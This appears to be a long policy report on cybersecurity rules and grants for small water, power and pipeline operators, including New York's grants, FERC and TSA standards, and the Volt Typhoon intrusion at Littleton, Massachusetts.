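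The average award was about $59,000, but amounts varied widely. Bonilla and Ostapiuk found awards on Long Island ranging from $16,500 to $445,200, with $349,000 going to the West Hempstead Water District. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Awards $9M to Strengthen Cybersecurity at 153 Water Systems* lists $308,500 for South Huntington's water district, $275,000 for the village of Bayville and $150,000 for Niagara County. Riverhead's sewer district got $278,285, according to Riverhead News-Review's *Riverhead receives nearly $300K to protect sewer system from cyberattacks* (2026). The six largest of these awards made up about a fifth of the money, and the other 147 projects averaged around $49,000 each. All six exceed the limits the state announced in March, and the state does not seem to have explained why.

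Long Island received about $4 million, some 44% of the total, with about 15% of the state's population. *State to grant $5.4 M to 150 NY municipalities* (Fisher and Needelman, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the governor as saying there was no particular reason "other than good applications". That is quite possibly true, but awarding security money by application favors places that have help finding grants and applying for them. Riverhead's head of IT says he is always looking for grants. About 30 Long Island water districts use the same engineering consultant, H2M, which gives them expertise that none would need full time. A village with two operators and no consultant is likely to need the money more and to write a worse application, if it applies at all.

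Newcomb, in the Adirondack mountains, won a grant for a project covering 300 people, far below the drinking water threshold. The grants can therefore help towns that the drinking water rule does not cover, which is a point in their favour. Newcomb's households could hardly pay for an assessment themselves, since at the $50,000 limit it would cost each of 120 households more than $400.

### What the money can buy

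An assessment often includes a penetration test, in which a hired firm tries to break in. Kreymborg told Bonilla and Ostapiuk that the firm first attacks from outside, then supplies a device that staff plug into the network to search for weaknesses from within. The town then gets a list of what to fix. James Neri of H2M said the fixes could range from new computers and software to a locked metal cage around a modem to stop visitors from plugging anything into it.

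The terms of the improvement grants are less clear. *Strengthening Essential Cybersecurity for Utilities and Resiliency Enhancement (SECURE) Program* (2026), a summary from the New York State Environmental Facilities Corporation, the public body that runs the grants, puts them at "up to 20% of net eligible costs", to a maximum of $100,000. Taken literally, this means a town would have to spend $500,000 to receive the full amount. The corporation may instead have meant that the town must pay 20% itself, in which case $125,000 of work would be enough. The awards fit the second reading better, because under the literal one South Huntington's $308,500 would mean that a single water district was planning about $1.5 million of security work.

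The corporation also excludes software sold by subscription, as monitoring services, antivirus products and backup systems now usually are. The exclusion is understandable for a one-time grant, since a town might drop a subscription when the money ran out. But the state's estimate is of annual costs, and a firewall bought with a grant still needs someone to update it. An average award would cover less than five months of spending at the ceiling, after which ratepayers would have to pay.

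Another difficulty is that a town must complete an assessment before it can apply for money to make improvements. A town that won an assessment grant in August will get its list of weaknesses around the time the rules take effect, and will then have to wait for another round of grants or pay for the repairs itself. If its drinking water system is above the threshold, the findings may also trigger the 48-hour and 120-day deadlines. In that case, the state-funded assessment would have helped create a bill for the town's customers. The town is still better off knowing its weaknesses, and it can meet the 120-day limit by starting work. MeriTalk SLG called the August awards the first round, so more money may follow.

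New York could pay for much more if it chose to. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Rubin's *NYS Governor Hochul Awards $9 Million in Cybersecurity Grants*, mentions a separate plan to invest $3.75 billion in clean water over five years. Covering the middle tier's ceiling of $42 million a year would take less than 6% of that plan's $750 million a year. Poorer states could afford less. Cynthia Kaiser, the former FBI official, praised New York's policies to StateScoop but said other states' choices would depend on their tax bases and willingness to regulate.

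The state also offers towns free help through the Environmental Facilities Corporation, whose community assistance teams hold one-to-one consultations and help with applications and good practice. For a village with no IT staff, an hour with someone who can identify which modem to disconnect could help more than a share of a grant. Nobody seems to have published how many towns have used the teams, or which ones.

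### What would count as success

As of early December 2026, it is too soon to judge compliance, because the main drinking water deadline is weeks away and the wastewater deadline is in March. The 153 awards are evidence that towns wanted the money, but not that any town is harder to attack. Many of the projects are assessments, which find weaknesses without fixing them.

The state comptroller audited municipalities over five years and concluded that the water sector's security was at a low level, which gives the state a rough baseline. Repeating those audits in 2028 with the same questions would be a better measure of security than the certificates due on 28 March 2027, which will mostly measure how many officials signed them. The number of reported attacks would be a poor measure in the first years, since it could rise only because utilities now have to report them.

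Two figures would be more useful. One is the share of serious weaknesses that systems fixed, rather than began to fix, within 120 days of reporting them. The Department of Health will receive the reports and could publish the share without naming any town. The other is the number of water controllers in New York that anyone can reach from the internet, counted before and after the deadlines and compared with the number in a neighbouring state without such a rule. Outside companies already scan the internet for exposed equipment, so this would cost little, although the scans don't always show who owns it.

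The threshold also creates a fairly good natural experiment, because towns of 3,000 and 3,600 people have similar budgets and equipment, but only the larger one has to follow the drinking water rule. If exposed controllers become rarer in the larger towns and stay as common in the smaller ones, the improvement is due to the rule. If both groups improve equally, the July scare or the free help is the likelier cause. The comparison would also show whether water rates rose faster in the larger towns, and by how much, which would replace the state's ceiling of $150,000 with an actual figure.

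## Power and pipeline rules that stop short of the smallest operators

Electric utilities and pipeline companies have the kind of compulsory federal security rules that water systems lack. The rules provide no money for compliance, and operators pass the cost on to their customers. Most small operators are exempt, which keeps their customers' bills down but leaves their security to local boards and managers.

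### How far the power standards reach

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate electricity grid. By law, it can certify an industry body to write reliability standards, which become compulsory when FERC approves them. That body is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the model for the industry-run organisation that AWWA wants for water. NERC and FERC staff both audit companies, and either body can enforce the standards.

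Twelve of the standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), deal with security. PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension* summarizes FERC's estimate that keeping the records for all of them costs the industry about $64 million a year. The standards apply to the bulk electric system, which is broadly the larger power plants, the high-voltage lines and the control rooms that run them. They don't cover equipment that only distributes power locally. State regulators oversee local distribution by investor-owned companies, but in most states a town or cooperative decides how well to protect its own network.

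FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) counts about 1,673 American organisations subject to the CIP standards. APPA's report lists 3,031 public, cooperative and investor-owned utilities. Even if all 1,673 were among them, 1,358 utilities (45%) would be outside the standards. The number outside must be higher, because many of the 1,673 own power plants or run parts of the grid and have no household customers.

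Utilities recover the cost of compliance through their rates. The 2005 law that made the standards compulsory also required FERC to let transmission owners charge customers for prudent spending on compliance. A town that buys electricity delivered over another company's lines pays part of this cost in its transmission charges. Its residents already help pay to secure the high-voltage grid, even if their own utility spends nothing to protect the computers that run the town's substation.

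### Lighter duties for low-impact sites

NERC sorts the computer systems it covers into high, medium and low impact, according to how much damage their loss or misuse could do to the grid. Most are low impact and have fewer requirements. Their owners have to control physical and electronic access and keep a plan for responding to attacks. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes two additions to these requirements, about suppliers' remote access, that FERC approved in 2023.

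The latest revision, CIP-003-11, followed a NERC review of whether the low tier took enough account of coordinated attacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). FERC approved it in March 2026. Owners will have to verify the identity of anyone who logs in remotely, protect passwords and other credentials as they cross the network, and watch for malicious traffic on all outside connections. The previous version required such monitoring only on suppliers' connections. A utility that properly verified remote users would prevent strangers from reaching its controllers through an unprotected modem, as intruders did at water systems in July.

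FERC counts 406 of the 1,673 organisations as small, meaning they have fewer than 500 employees. It expects each to spend about $19,000 putting the new controls in place and $14,938 on paperwork over three years, or $33,938 in total. An average public power utility, with just under 13,000 customers, could cover that with a one-time charge of about $2.60 per customer. A utility with 1,000 customers would need to charge each of them $34. FERC concluded that the cost was not significant for small organisations.

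FERC's $19,000 estimate may be too low for the smallest utilities. FERC treats it as a one-time cost, but monitoring traffic is useful only if someone checks the alerts every week and can act on them. New York estimated up to $150,000 a year for a small or mid-sized water system, though for a much wider set of duties. Paperwork makes up 44% of FERC's figure, which is a lot for a utility that may have one person doing both security and records.

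Two members of the public objected that the standard did not go far enough. Tammer Haddad argued that it would require utilities to detect intruders but not to do much about them, and asked FERC to set up a federal task force to build shared security services for small utilities. FERC replied that the standard already requires response plans and that a task force was outside the scope of the decision. Trade associations, including those for public power and cooperatives, supported the standard as written. The smallest utilities that the standards cover therefore got a new duty, but FERC did not adopt the proposal most likely to help them carry it out.

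### Colonial Pipeline and the emergency directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines and did not track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

In May 2021 a Russia-based criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial's 5,500 miles of pipeline, which carry petrol and other fuels along the East Coast, were out of service for about a week. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) attributes the disruption to steps taken to protect the control equipment. Plymouth similarly lost some of its remote control when it disconnected its own sites. Drivers queued for petrol, and the federal government declared a regional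 emergency. The outage is a large example of an externality, since most of the drivers who queued had no say in Colonial's security spending.

TSA issued its first directive on 26 May. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the directive gave operators 12 hours to report an incident to CISA and required them to have a cybersecurity coordinator available at all times. They also had to assess their practices and plan how to fix any gaps. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. Operators objected, and The Record reported that TSA had to revise the second directive to give operators' security staff more flexibility.

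TSA has extended the directives repeatedly. The version that took effect in May 2025 applied to operators that TSA had notified before 26 July 2022 that their pipelines were critical, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). These operators must separate their networks, control access and monitor continuously.

### What the proposed rule would cover

In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule to replace the directives. Each operator would compare its security with a target every year, and TSA would have to approve its plan for reaching the target. The operator would have up to three years to close any gaps. Assessors with no personal financial stake in the results would test at least a third of the operator's security measures each year.

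The rule would apply to 115 of about 2,105 pipeline systems, or 5.5%. The main thresholds depend on volume.

| Type of operator | Main threshold | Share of national volume covered |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and other hazardous liquids | More than 50 million barrels delivered a year | About 90% |
| Long-distance gas | More than 275 million dekatherms (a unit of energy) delivered a year | 80–90%, together with local gas |
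| Local gas | At least 275,000 meters | 80–90%, together with long-distance gas |
| Liquefied natural gas | Imports gas, or stores it for the coldest days | Not given (nine facilities) |

A smaller operator would also qualify if more than 200 miles of its pipeline could affect a "high consequence area", a safety regulator's term for places such as towns where a leak would do most harm. It would also qualify if it had a contract to supply the military with more than 70,000 barrels of hazardous liquids a year. The military test is sensible because a base's fuel supply matters to the whole country, even if the company providing it is small.

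TSA gave several reasons for stopping there. The largest systems carry most of the fuel, so an attack on one could cause a sustained disruption that affects national security or the economy, and a 2007 law already required TSA to identify the most critical operators. TSA also said that covering all 2,105 would be "unnecessarily expensive" for the expected benefit, and that it could not supervise them without more staff and money, a reason unrelated to the risk that small operators pose. Across pipelines, railways and buses, TSA expected to spend only $14.2 million over ten years on its own part of the work, less than 1% of the total cost.

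TSA put the ten-year cost for all types of transport at $2.16 billion, including $580 million for pipelines, with future spending discounted at 7% a year. The pipeline share is equivalent to ten equal yearly payments of about $83 million, or $718,000 for each of the 115 operators. That spending would be justified if it prevented one disruption every ten years that would have cost the public about $830 million. A local gas company with 275,000 customers could cover the average cost with $2.60 a year per customer. A town system with 5,000 customers would need $144 per customer if it had the same costs, or $14 if its costs were a tenth as high.

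As with New York's water rules, the case for an exemption is much weaker for the cheapest duties. TSA proposed the full programme for 73 of about 620 freight railroads, but wanted all of them to name a cybersecurity contact and report incidents, because exempting small railroads from the expensive duties "does not mean that cybersecurity should be ignored". Small pipelines would have neither duty. A separate CISA proposal would require about 316,000 organisations in many sectors to report serious incidents, but it generally exempts small businesses and was still unfinished in June 2026, eight months after Congress's deadline.

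### The comments, and where the rule stands

The American Public Gas Association (APGA) represents gas utilities owned by towns and other public bodies. St.Pierre (2025) wrote in *APGA Submits Comment on TSA Security Rulemaking* that most APGA members are outside the directives and probably outside the proposed rule, but that the rule could bring in more of them. APGA and six other trade groups asked TSA to limit the rule to computer systems that operators themselves designate as critical. They also asked TSA not to take possession of sensitive security information, to leave staffing decisions to operators, to reconsider how much compliance work it was demanding, and to have enough resources for the job.

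None of the six requests was for money to help small utilities improve, perhaps because APGA was speaking alongside much larger companies. The joint letter published by GPA Midstream (2025), apparently the one APGA signed, was written on behalf of every part of the oil and gas industry, including refineries. Two years earlier, APGA had written on its own behalf. The requests listed in *APGA Provides Response to TSA* (Saulters, 2023) better fit a small utility, and included requirements that scale with size and warnings that go both ways between the government and utilities.

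The American Gas Association (AGA, 2025), whose members are mostly larger companies, called the proposal "an imperative regulation" and said it supported reasonable rules. It was less supportive of how TSA had used its emergency powers. CyberScoop reported that Kimberly Denbow, an AGA vice president, told a congressional hearing in November 2024 that the first directives were too prescriptive and that TSA's updates were costly. She asked Congress to limit the use of directives.

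The rule was not final when the Congressional Research Service reported on it on 26 June 2026, and it does not appear to have become final by early December, more than five years after Colonial. The *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* from DHS, TSA's parent department, lists three rules that TSA planned to issue in the fiscal year that ended in September, and the pipeline rule is not among them. The Congressional Research Service thinks that President Trump's orders to cut regulation could delay the pipeline rule and narrow its scope. Meanwhile, the largest operators remain under directives that TSA designed for an emergency.

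### Did either regime improve security?

No public study appears to have measured operators' defences before and after either set of rules. In its order, FERC explains why the new controls should reduce risk, but gives no audit results, violation counts or incident figures for earlier versions.

Audit results would also be a limited measure of security. Under the new standard, operators do not have to file anything with FERC or NERC, but they keep documents that auditors use to judge compliance. A violation therefore often means that a utility could not prove it had followed a process, even if its security is good. A utility with perfect records may have no violations even if nobody reads its alerts. The number of violations also depends on how many audits NERC conducts, so a rise could reflect closer inspection as easily as worse security.

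Some figures would measure capability better, such as how long utilities take to detect a test intrusion and shut it out. Michael Ravnitzky, the other objector to FERC's standard, similarly proposed that utilities report anonymised indicators of their detection and response. He wanted a study to include such measures, but FERC declined to order it because NERC was already reviewing the risks to low-impact sites. NERC's plan for that work, published in January 2026, sets no fixed timeline for each recommendation.

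The evidence on pipelines is no better. GAO found in December 2022 that TSA had no way to measure whether its work on internet-connected devices in transport was effective, and TSA had still not fixed this by November 2024. TSA's summary of the benefits of its proposed rule repeatedly uses "could" and "potential". It relies on "industry experience", with a footnote to a television station's report about a 2021 intrusion at New York's transit agency.

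The proposed rule would at least produce better evidence, because independent assessors would have to test whether each measure works. The results would go to TSA and the company's leaders. TSA withholds sensitive security information from the public, so outsiders would probably see the results only if TSA published totals.

The lack of evidence does not mean the rules failed. Colonial's security is probably better than it was in 2021, and a company that has to show TSA a plan for separating its networks is more likely to separate them. But nobody can say how much the spending has reduced risk, so it is hard to judge whether small operators lose much by being exempt.

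### Small operators hit together

The usual argument for a threshold is that small operators affect few people, and the pipeline figures support it. If the 115 covered operators carry about 85% of the country's volume, they average 0.74% each, while the other 1,990 average less than 0.01%. An attacker would have to stop about 100 average exempt operators to interrupt as much fuel as by stopping one average covered operator. This rough calculation lumps oil and gas together, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

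An attack on a hundred small pipelines seemed unlikely when each target needed its own skilled attacker. It seems less unlikely since July, when CISA counted more than 100 affected systems in the water sector in a single month. Such an attack would still cut off only about as much fuel as the loss of a single large company, so TSA's threshold holds up fairly well if the aim is to protect the national fuel supply.

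The case for exempting the smallest operators is much weaker if the aim is to protect people. A town that loses its gas in January is just as cold whether the utility has 5,000 customers or 500,000. After a gas outage, workers usually have to visit every home to turn the supply back on safely, so a brief attack could leave people without heating for days. At FEMA's rate, a day without power in 100 towns of 5,000 people would cost about $100 million, even if none of those towns were important to the national grid.

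Power grids must also match supply to demand at every moment across a whole region. Suppose 25 low-impact sites each control 50 megawatts of generation. Losing one would be routine, but losing all of them in the same minute would remove 1,250 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A system that sorts sites by the damage each could do alone would still put all 25 in the lowest tier. When FERC approved the new standard, it accepted the argument that low-impact sites could do serious damage together, which is the main reason those sites now have to do more. Commenters on both sides agreed that coordinated attacks through remote access were a risk to the whole system.

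AI strengthens the argument because it reduces the work of adapting an attack to each additional site. TSA's proposal quoted a government assessment that attackers had begun testing AI-developed malware against targets including pipelines. The proposal's thresholds date from 2024, before the Monterrey intrusion and well before any model could get through a hardened network for $168.

### Small operators as a way in

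Attackers can also use a small operator to reach a larger one. FERC hopes the new controls will make it harder to break into a low-impact system and move from there to a medium or high-impact one. Haddad and Ravnitzky pointed out that an intruder could first get into the low-impact system from equipment the standards do not cover. That equipment could include the office network of an exempt town utility with a data link to its power supplier. FERC answered that the new standard and NERC's continuing work would address some of these concerns.

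This risk is a good reason to guard the connection, but it doesn't mean the small utility has to pay. The larger company can check every login and watch all the traffic on its own side of the link, which is roughly what the new standard requires. It has more at stake, more staff and more customers to share the cost. In Varian's terms, it has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, and it might save money by paying to secure the town's side too.

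Guarding the link protects the larger company's customers but not the town's customers. An exempt utility also can't rely on being too small to interest a foreign government, since hackers linked to China got into the municipal power utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. A few requirements for every operator with remotely accessible equipment, such as a named contact, incident reports and a second check on remote logins, would deal with the worst exposure. They would cost a few thousand dollars per utility, far less than either TSA's programme or FERC's low-impact standard. But a utility with two employees would still need someone to show it what to do, and neither TSA nor FERC has offered to pay for that.

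## Federal grants and the power utility at Littleton, Massachusetts

Littleton received federal help that neither TSA nor FERC pays for. Its municipal electricity and water department serves two towns northwest of Boston with a combined population of about 15,000. The department generates no power and owns no transmission lines, so the CIP standards don't apply to it. Chinese state hackers still spent most of 2023 in its network. The federal government had already begun paying for security sensors there, and later sent investigators and engineers free of charge.

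### Ten months in the network

The intruders belonged to Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies say works for the Chinese government and breaks into infrastructure so it can cause disruption in a future conflict. China denies involvement. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* dates the break-in to February 2023.

The intruders came in through a firewall with a known flaw. Lyons, who interviewed the general manager, Nick Lawler, for The Register, reports that the firewall's maker released a fix in December 2022 and that the contractor maintaining the utility's network had still not installed it the following August. By these dates, the fix was about two months old when the intruders arrived, although Lawler called the flaw a "zero-day", one that attackers exploit before a fix exists, in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*.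 Littleton was already paying the contractor to maintain the network, so paying it more would not have helped. The utility later fired the contractor.

Dragos supplied the sensors through an agreement between APPA and the Energy Department that subsidised monitoring of control networks at public utilities. Lyons reports that Dragos installed them in August 2023, while APPA says they had been in place for only a month or two when the utility learned of the breach.

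The utility found out from the FBI. An agent phoned Lawler on the Friday before Thanksgiving and asked him to click on a link. Lawler thought the call was a scam and told the agent to come to the office on Monday, and federal officials did.

The sensors had therefore been running for one to three months with the intruders inside, and had not led anyone to warn Littleton. A likely reason, according to CyberInsider's *Chinese state hackers maintained year-long access to U.S. electric utility network*, is that Dragos had not yet fully connected its threat-hunting service, in which analysts search the sensors' data for intruders. Dragos sped up that work after the FBI's call. According to its case study (Dragos, 2025), it then confirmed that the intruders were moving from machine to machine, close to the control equipment. Lawler told APPA that the activity logs made the breach real to him.

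The accounts disagree about how exposed the controls were. According to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of a trade article, the separation between Littleton's networks kept the intruders out of the control systems. APPA describes a flat network, in which anyone with an administrator's login could reach everything, and Dragos lists mixed office and control traffic among the utility's problems. The flat network is more likely, because that account comes from the people who worked on the site. If so, the intruders may have stopped short of the controls because they only wanted information. A Dragos expert told The Record that they were after operating procedures and the layout of the grid, though Lawler told Lyons he would not say they had compromised anything about the substation or engineering.

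Federal officials asked Littleton to leave the security hole open for about a month so that they could watch the intruders. Lawler was uneasy but agreed, because the same group had hit other utilities. This put Littleton's customers at risk to help make other towns safer. The intruders were gone a week before Christmas. Littleton then rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's experts. In August 2024, government testers spent three weeks trying to break in and found that the defences worked.

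| Help | Who paid | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Federal taxpayers (FBI) | Told the utility it had intruders |
| Sensors and analysts | Energy Department, through APPA | Showed where the intruders had been |
| Advice on a new network | Federal taxpayers (CISA) | Separated the important systems |
| Break-in test | Federal taxpayers | Checked the new defences |
| Firewall upkeep | Littleton's customers, through a contractor | Failed, which let the intruders in |

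### What one success can prove

Littleton is almost certainly harder to attack than it was in 2023. Its network has been redesigned and is continuously monitored, and outsiders have tested its security. This is better evidence of improvement than any public study offers for the CIP standards or TSA's directives.

The Littleton case is weaker evidence for the grant. Without the FBI's call, the sensors might have exposed the intruders once the analysts were fully connected, or the data might have continued to go unread. Without the sensors, the FBI would still have called and CISA would still have helped with the rebuilding, but with less information about what to clean up. The subsidy improved the investigation. It probably also improved the odds of catching the next intruder, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

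Littleton is also one of about 200 victims on the FBI's list, and the one whose manager gives interviews. Some of the others may have had sensors that caught nothing, or may have found the intruders without a subsidy. Dragos's case study is a sales document that ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. It would be useful to compare how long the intruders stayed in the networks of listed utilities with and without monitoring. The FBI could make that comparison but does not seem to have published one.

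Giving every utility the help Littleton received would also be expensive. Dragos reported in early 2025 that APPA's programmes had awarded over $14 million to 32 utilities for 78 projects, or about $440,000 per utility. At that average, covering all of the country's 1,998 public power utilities would cost about $870 million, not counting cooperatives or the time of FBI agents and CISA engineers.

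### The Energy Department's programme

The 2021 infrastructure law provided $250 million over fiscal 2022 to 2026 for the Rural and Municipal Utility Advanced Cybersecurity Grant and Technical Assistance Program, which offers grants or technical help to cooperatives, public power utilities and small investor-owned companies. Littleton's sensors probably came from a separate, earlier arrangement, because the Department of Energy did not announce the programme's prize competition, worth nearly $9 million, until 30 August 2023, or a $70 million call for grant applications until that November.

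Those two announcements account for less than a third of the money. The department accepted applications for the $70 million until June 2024. In 2026 it began notifying APPA's members of new awards, including $2 million for APPA itself to help members respond to attacks. It is hard to tell how much of the $250 million has reached utilities, or which utilities have received it.

The slow pace may be common across the department, which had paid out only 4.8% of its infrastructure-law money by 17 December 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. At that rate, the cybersecurity programme would have paid out about $12 million after four years, although payments always lag behind awards. The department also cancelled 321 awards worth $7.56 billion in October 2025. Four electric cooperatives stood to lose $66.3 million, apparently not from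 the cybersecurity programme, according to Co-op News' *Electric co-op projects lose federal funding grants*. There is no public evidence of cancellations within the programme, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of it.

Spread evenly over the 2,857 public and cooperative utilities, $250 million over five years is about $17,500 each a year. That is close to the $19,000 FERC estimates as the one-time cost of putting its new low-impact controls in place, so it could matter to a small utility. It would fall far short of paying for what Littleton received.

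The U.S. House of Representatives has passed a bill to renew the programme, which APPA calls a once-in-a-generation opportunity. The bill gives the programme two objectives, to deploy advanced security technology and to bring more utilities into programmes that share threat information. A utility could meet both with sensors that nobody watches, which is roughly what Littleton had in October 2023. An objective such as finding and removing a test intruder within a day would be harder to meet but more useful.

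An earlier draft of the renewal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rural and Municipal Utility Cybersecurity Act* (2026), admits investor-owned companies that sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year, about what 380,000 American homes use. A company near that limit can afford a security team. The draft also admits partnerships that include at least six eligible utilities, which is more useful to a village because one application can cover several operators. The renewal does not appear to have become law by early December.

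### The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program

The same 2021 law created a larger program, worth $1 billion over four years, for governments of every kind. FEMA runs the finances and CISA reviews the projects. States apply for the money rather than towns. Each state sets up a planning committee, writes a cybersecurity plan with 16 required elements, and then distributes the money.

According to GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), states must pass at least 80% of the grant money to local governments. At least a quarter of that share, or 20% of the total, must go to rural ones.

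Recipients also have to pay a share of the cost, and the minimum share rose every year. GAO gives the shares for 2022, 2023 and 2025. The 2024 figure and the discount for group projects come from OpenGrants, a commercial grants website.

| Fiscal year | Federal money authorised | Minimum match | Local share of a $100,000 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $200 million | 10% | $10,000 |
| 2023 | $400 million | 20% | $20,000 |
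| 2024 | $300 million | 30% | $30,000 |
| 2025 | $100 million | 40% (30% for groups) | $40,000 |

From 2023, projects funded by the grants had to work towards a list of basic practices that included a second check on logins, backups, an end to known or default passwords, and the removal of outdated equipment exposed to the internet. Several of these would have helped against the July 2026 attacks. But recipients had until the end of a four-year period to begin, so a town could accept money in 2023 and still be using a default password in 2026 without breaking the terms.

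### How much reached water and power

By 1 August 2024, two years into the scheme, the Department of Homeland Security had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects. That was 29% of the $600 million authorised for the first two years.

GAO sorted the projects by purpose rather than recipient, so its figures don't show what share of the money went to utilities. Equipment upgrades received about $22 million, monitoring $22 million, risk assessments $20 million and training $15 million, while projects that combined several purposes received $75 million. Only one of GAO's examples is plainly about water, a project to list the computerised devices in a sample of localities. It and two other projects cost about $600,000 together, so it received less than 0.4% of the money. Other projects may have covered a town's water department along with its other offices.

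A low share would not be surprising, because the programme covers schools, courts, police and emergency call centres. Another of the three projects in that small group serves 178 school districts with 190,000 students. Nicole Tisdale, who helped to design the programme at the White House, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that it "falls short for rural water" because water has to compete with every other state priority. She concluded in *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026) that more money for the same design would not fix this.

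### Still waiting for renewal

The programme's authority expired at the end of September 2025. The deal that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026 but added no money, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025). In November 2025 the House passed the PILLAR Act, which would have renewed the programme into the 2030s, but it stalled in the Senate. A rival Senate bill offered $300 million for one year, with the federal government paying up to 60% of most projects and 70% of others, according to PolicyRisk's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Reauthorization Act*. That would have kept the share recipients must pay at its 2025 level, the highest so far.

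The July attacks prompted new requests for money. AWWA (2026) asked Congress in August to renew the grants, and the states' technology chiefs made the same request (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*). Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking in November, citing AI-powered attacks (StateTech, 2026, *States to Congress*). Congress does not appear to have renewed the programme by early December. The government's temporary funding expires on 11 December.

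The Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Bennie Thompson, who is in line to lead the House homeland security committee, promised to extend the grants and to improve support for water in particular (Starks 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Each year's awards last four years, so existing projects can continue meanwhile. The final round, for which FEMA (2025) offered $91.75 million, can pay for work until about 2029.

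### The cost of applying

Eight of the nine state and territorial agencies GAO interviewed had trouble with their applications in the first year. One lost its grants specialist and then struggled to get into FEMA's system, which let only one person per applicant submit. Tisdale complains that the local competitions that follow favour towns with grant writers. Nearly half of New York's awards by value went to Long Island, which fits that complaint.

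Defenders of the grants can point to demand. Government Technology reported that one state had so many proposals in the first year that it promised them about $2 million of the next year's $7 million. But this doesn't show that the towns that didn't apply had no need.

A state can avoid most of the problem by buying a service and giving it to every town. Several states planned to use their grants this way, buying repeated scans of municipal networks for weaknesses. A village then only has to accept the help, although someone there still has to act on the results. GAO's *Numerous Programs Provide Cybersecurity Support to State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Governments* (2023) identifies 27 other federal grant programmes that could pay for local cybersecurity. None of them existed mainly for that purpose, and a town with two operators is unlikely to search through them.

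### One-time money and yearly bills

Much of the cost of security recurs every year. Littleton's new network was mostly a one-time job, but the sensors are useful only while analysts read what they record, and someone has to pay those analysts every year. Seven of the nine agencies in GAO's study worried about keeping projects going after the grants ended. One official said small municipalities may be choosing "between spending on paving roads or cybersecurity practices".

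If a grant pays for the illustrative $40,000-a-year security package for four years in a town of 3,300, the town has to find about $12 per resident in the fifth year or drop the package. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the package pays for itself in the utility's own accounts at a 40% yearly chance of attack but not at 10%, so the utility should keep it at 40% and would drop it at 10%. A temporary grant therefore does more good as attacks become more common, provided the board believes the estimate of the risk. Four years of alerts from the utility's own network may persuade the board more than a consultant could.

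One state rejected applications that did not explain who would pay later. Others planned to turn to FEMA's general security grants, though five agencies said those would not be enough. One official said it was hard to make security a priority within the state government because no clear mandate required organisations to set aside a share of their funding for it, and staff had to justify every project. A rule requiring organisations to keep the equipment running would complement the grants that bought it, but the programme did not include one.

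Yearly costs may also use up a growing share of the remaining money. The federal government has cut some of its funding for the information-sharing centre that gave free monitoring and warnings to 18,000 state and local bodies, including some public utilities. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* now says governments can spend their grants on membership. A town that does so is using money from one federal programme to replace what another used to fund, and is no safer than before.

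### The match

A match has a good purpose, since a town that pays part of the cost has a reason to choose work it needs. The Gordon–Loeb example suggests how large the share should be. The utility there bears only a ninth of the total loss from a successful attack. If it also pays a ninth of the cost of security, its own best choice becomes the best choice for everyone. Formally, a utility that pays a share s of each dollar spends up to the point where

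(az + 1)² = apL/s

and dividing its own loss L by a ninth gives the same result as putting in everyone's loss.

With a 10% chance of attack and a match of a ninth, or 11%, the utility would choose $50,000 of security, the best amount for everyone. With a 40% match it would choose about $22,000. If AI raises the chance of attack to 40%, the utility would choose $110,000 with the lower match and about $53,000 with the higher one. So the 10% match of 2022 was about right for a utility like this one, and the 40% match of 2025 would have produced less than half the security worth having. Congress raised the match while the case for a low one was growing. The numbers in this example are invented, but the direction holds for any operator whose failures mostly hurt other people.

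A higher match requirement limits utilities with small budgets to smaller projects. A utility with only $10,000 to spend could take part in a $100,000 project at a 10% match, but only a $25,000 project at 40%. Tisdale adds that recipients have to spend first and claim the money back later. Under that rule, the utility could not start the $100,000 project unless someone lent it the other $90,000.

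Six of GAO's nine agencies reported trouble with the match, and one said the requirement kept smaller communities out while larger ones could absorb the cost. The programme allowed hardship waivers, and one state that could not pay even 10% received them for 2022 and 2023. Some states can also pay part of the match for their towns. Both kinds of help depend on the state government, so a village's chance of getting either varies by state.

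### Utilities that neither scheme covers

The Energy Department's money is for protecting electricity systems, not water, although Littleton runs both from one office. The State and Local programme is for governments, so privately owned water companies, small pipeline companies and the 859 electric cooperatives could not normally receive the local share. Cooperatives can turn to the Energy Department, but a private water company serving 2,000 people or a family firm with 40 miles of gas pipe has neither source of funding.

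Even an eligible town could reasonably have thought the State and Local grants were for office computers, since the law refers to "information systems". The renewal bills would clarify this by listing operational technology and AI systems among the permitted uses, according to Western Water's *Cybersecurity grants for states and tribes move through Congress* (2025).

One argument for excluding private companies is that taxpayers should not pay for work that shareholders would otherwise have to fund. This is convincing for a large company, but less so for a small one whose customers would pay through their rates anyway, and whose failure would hurt the same sort of town as a public utility's would.

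### Dollars counted, results not

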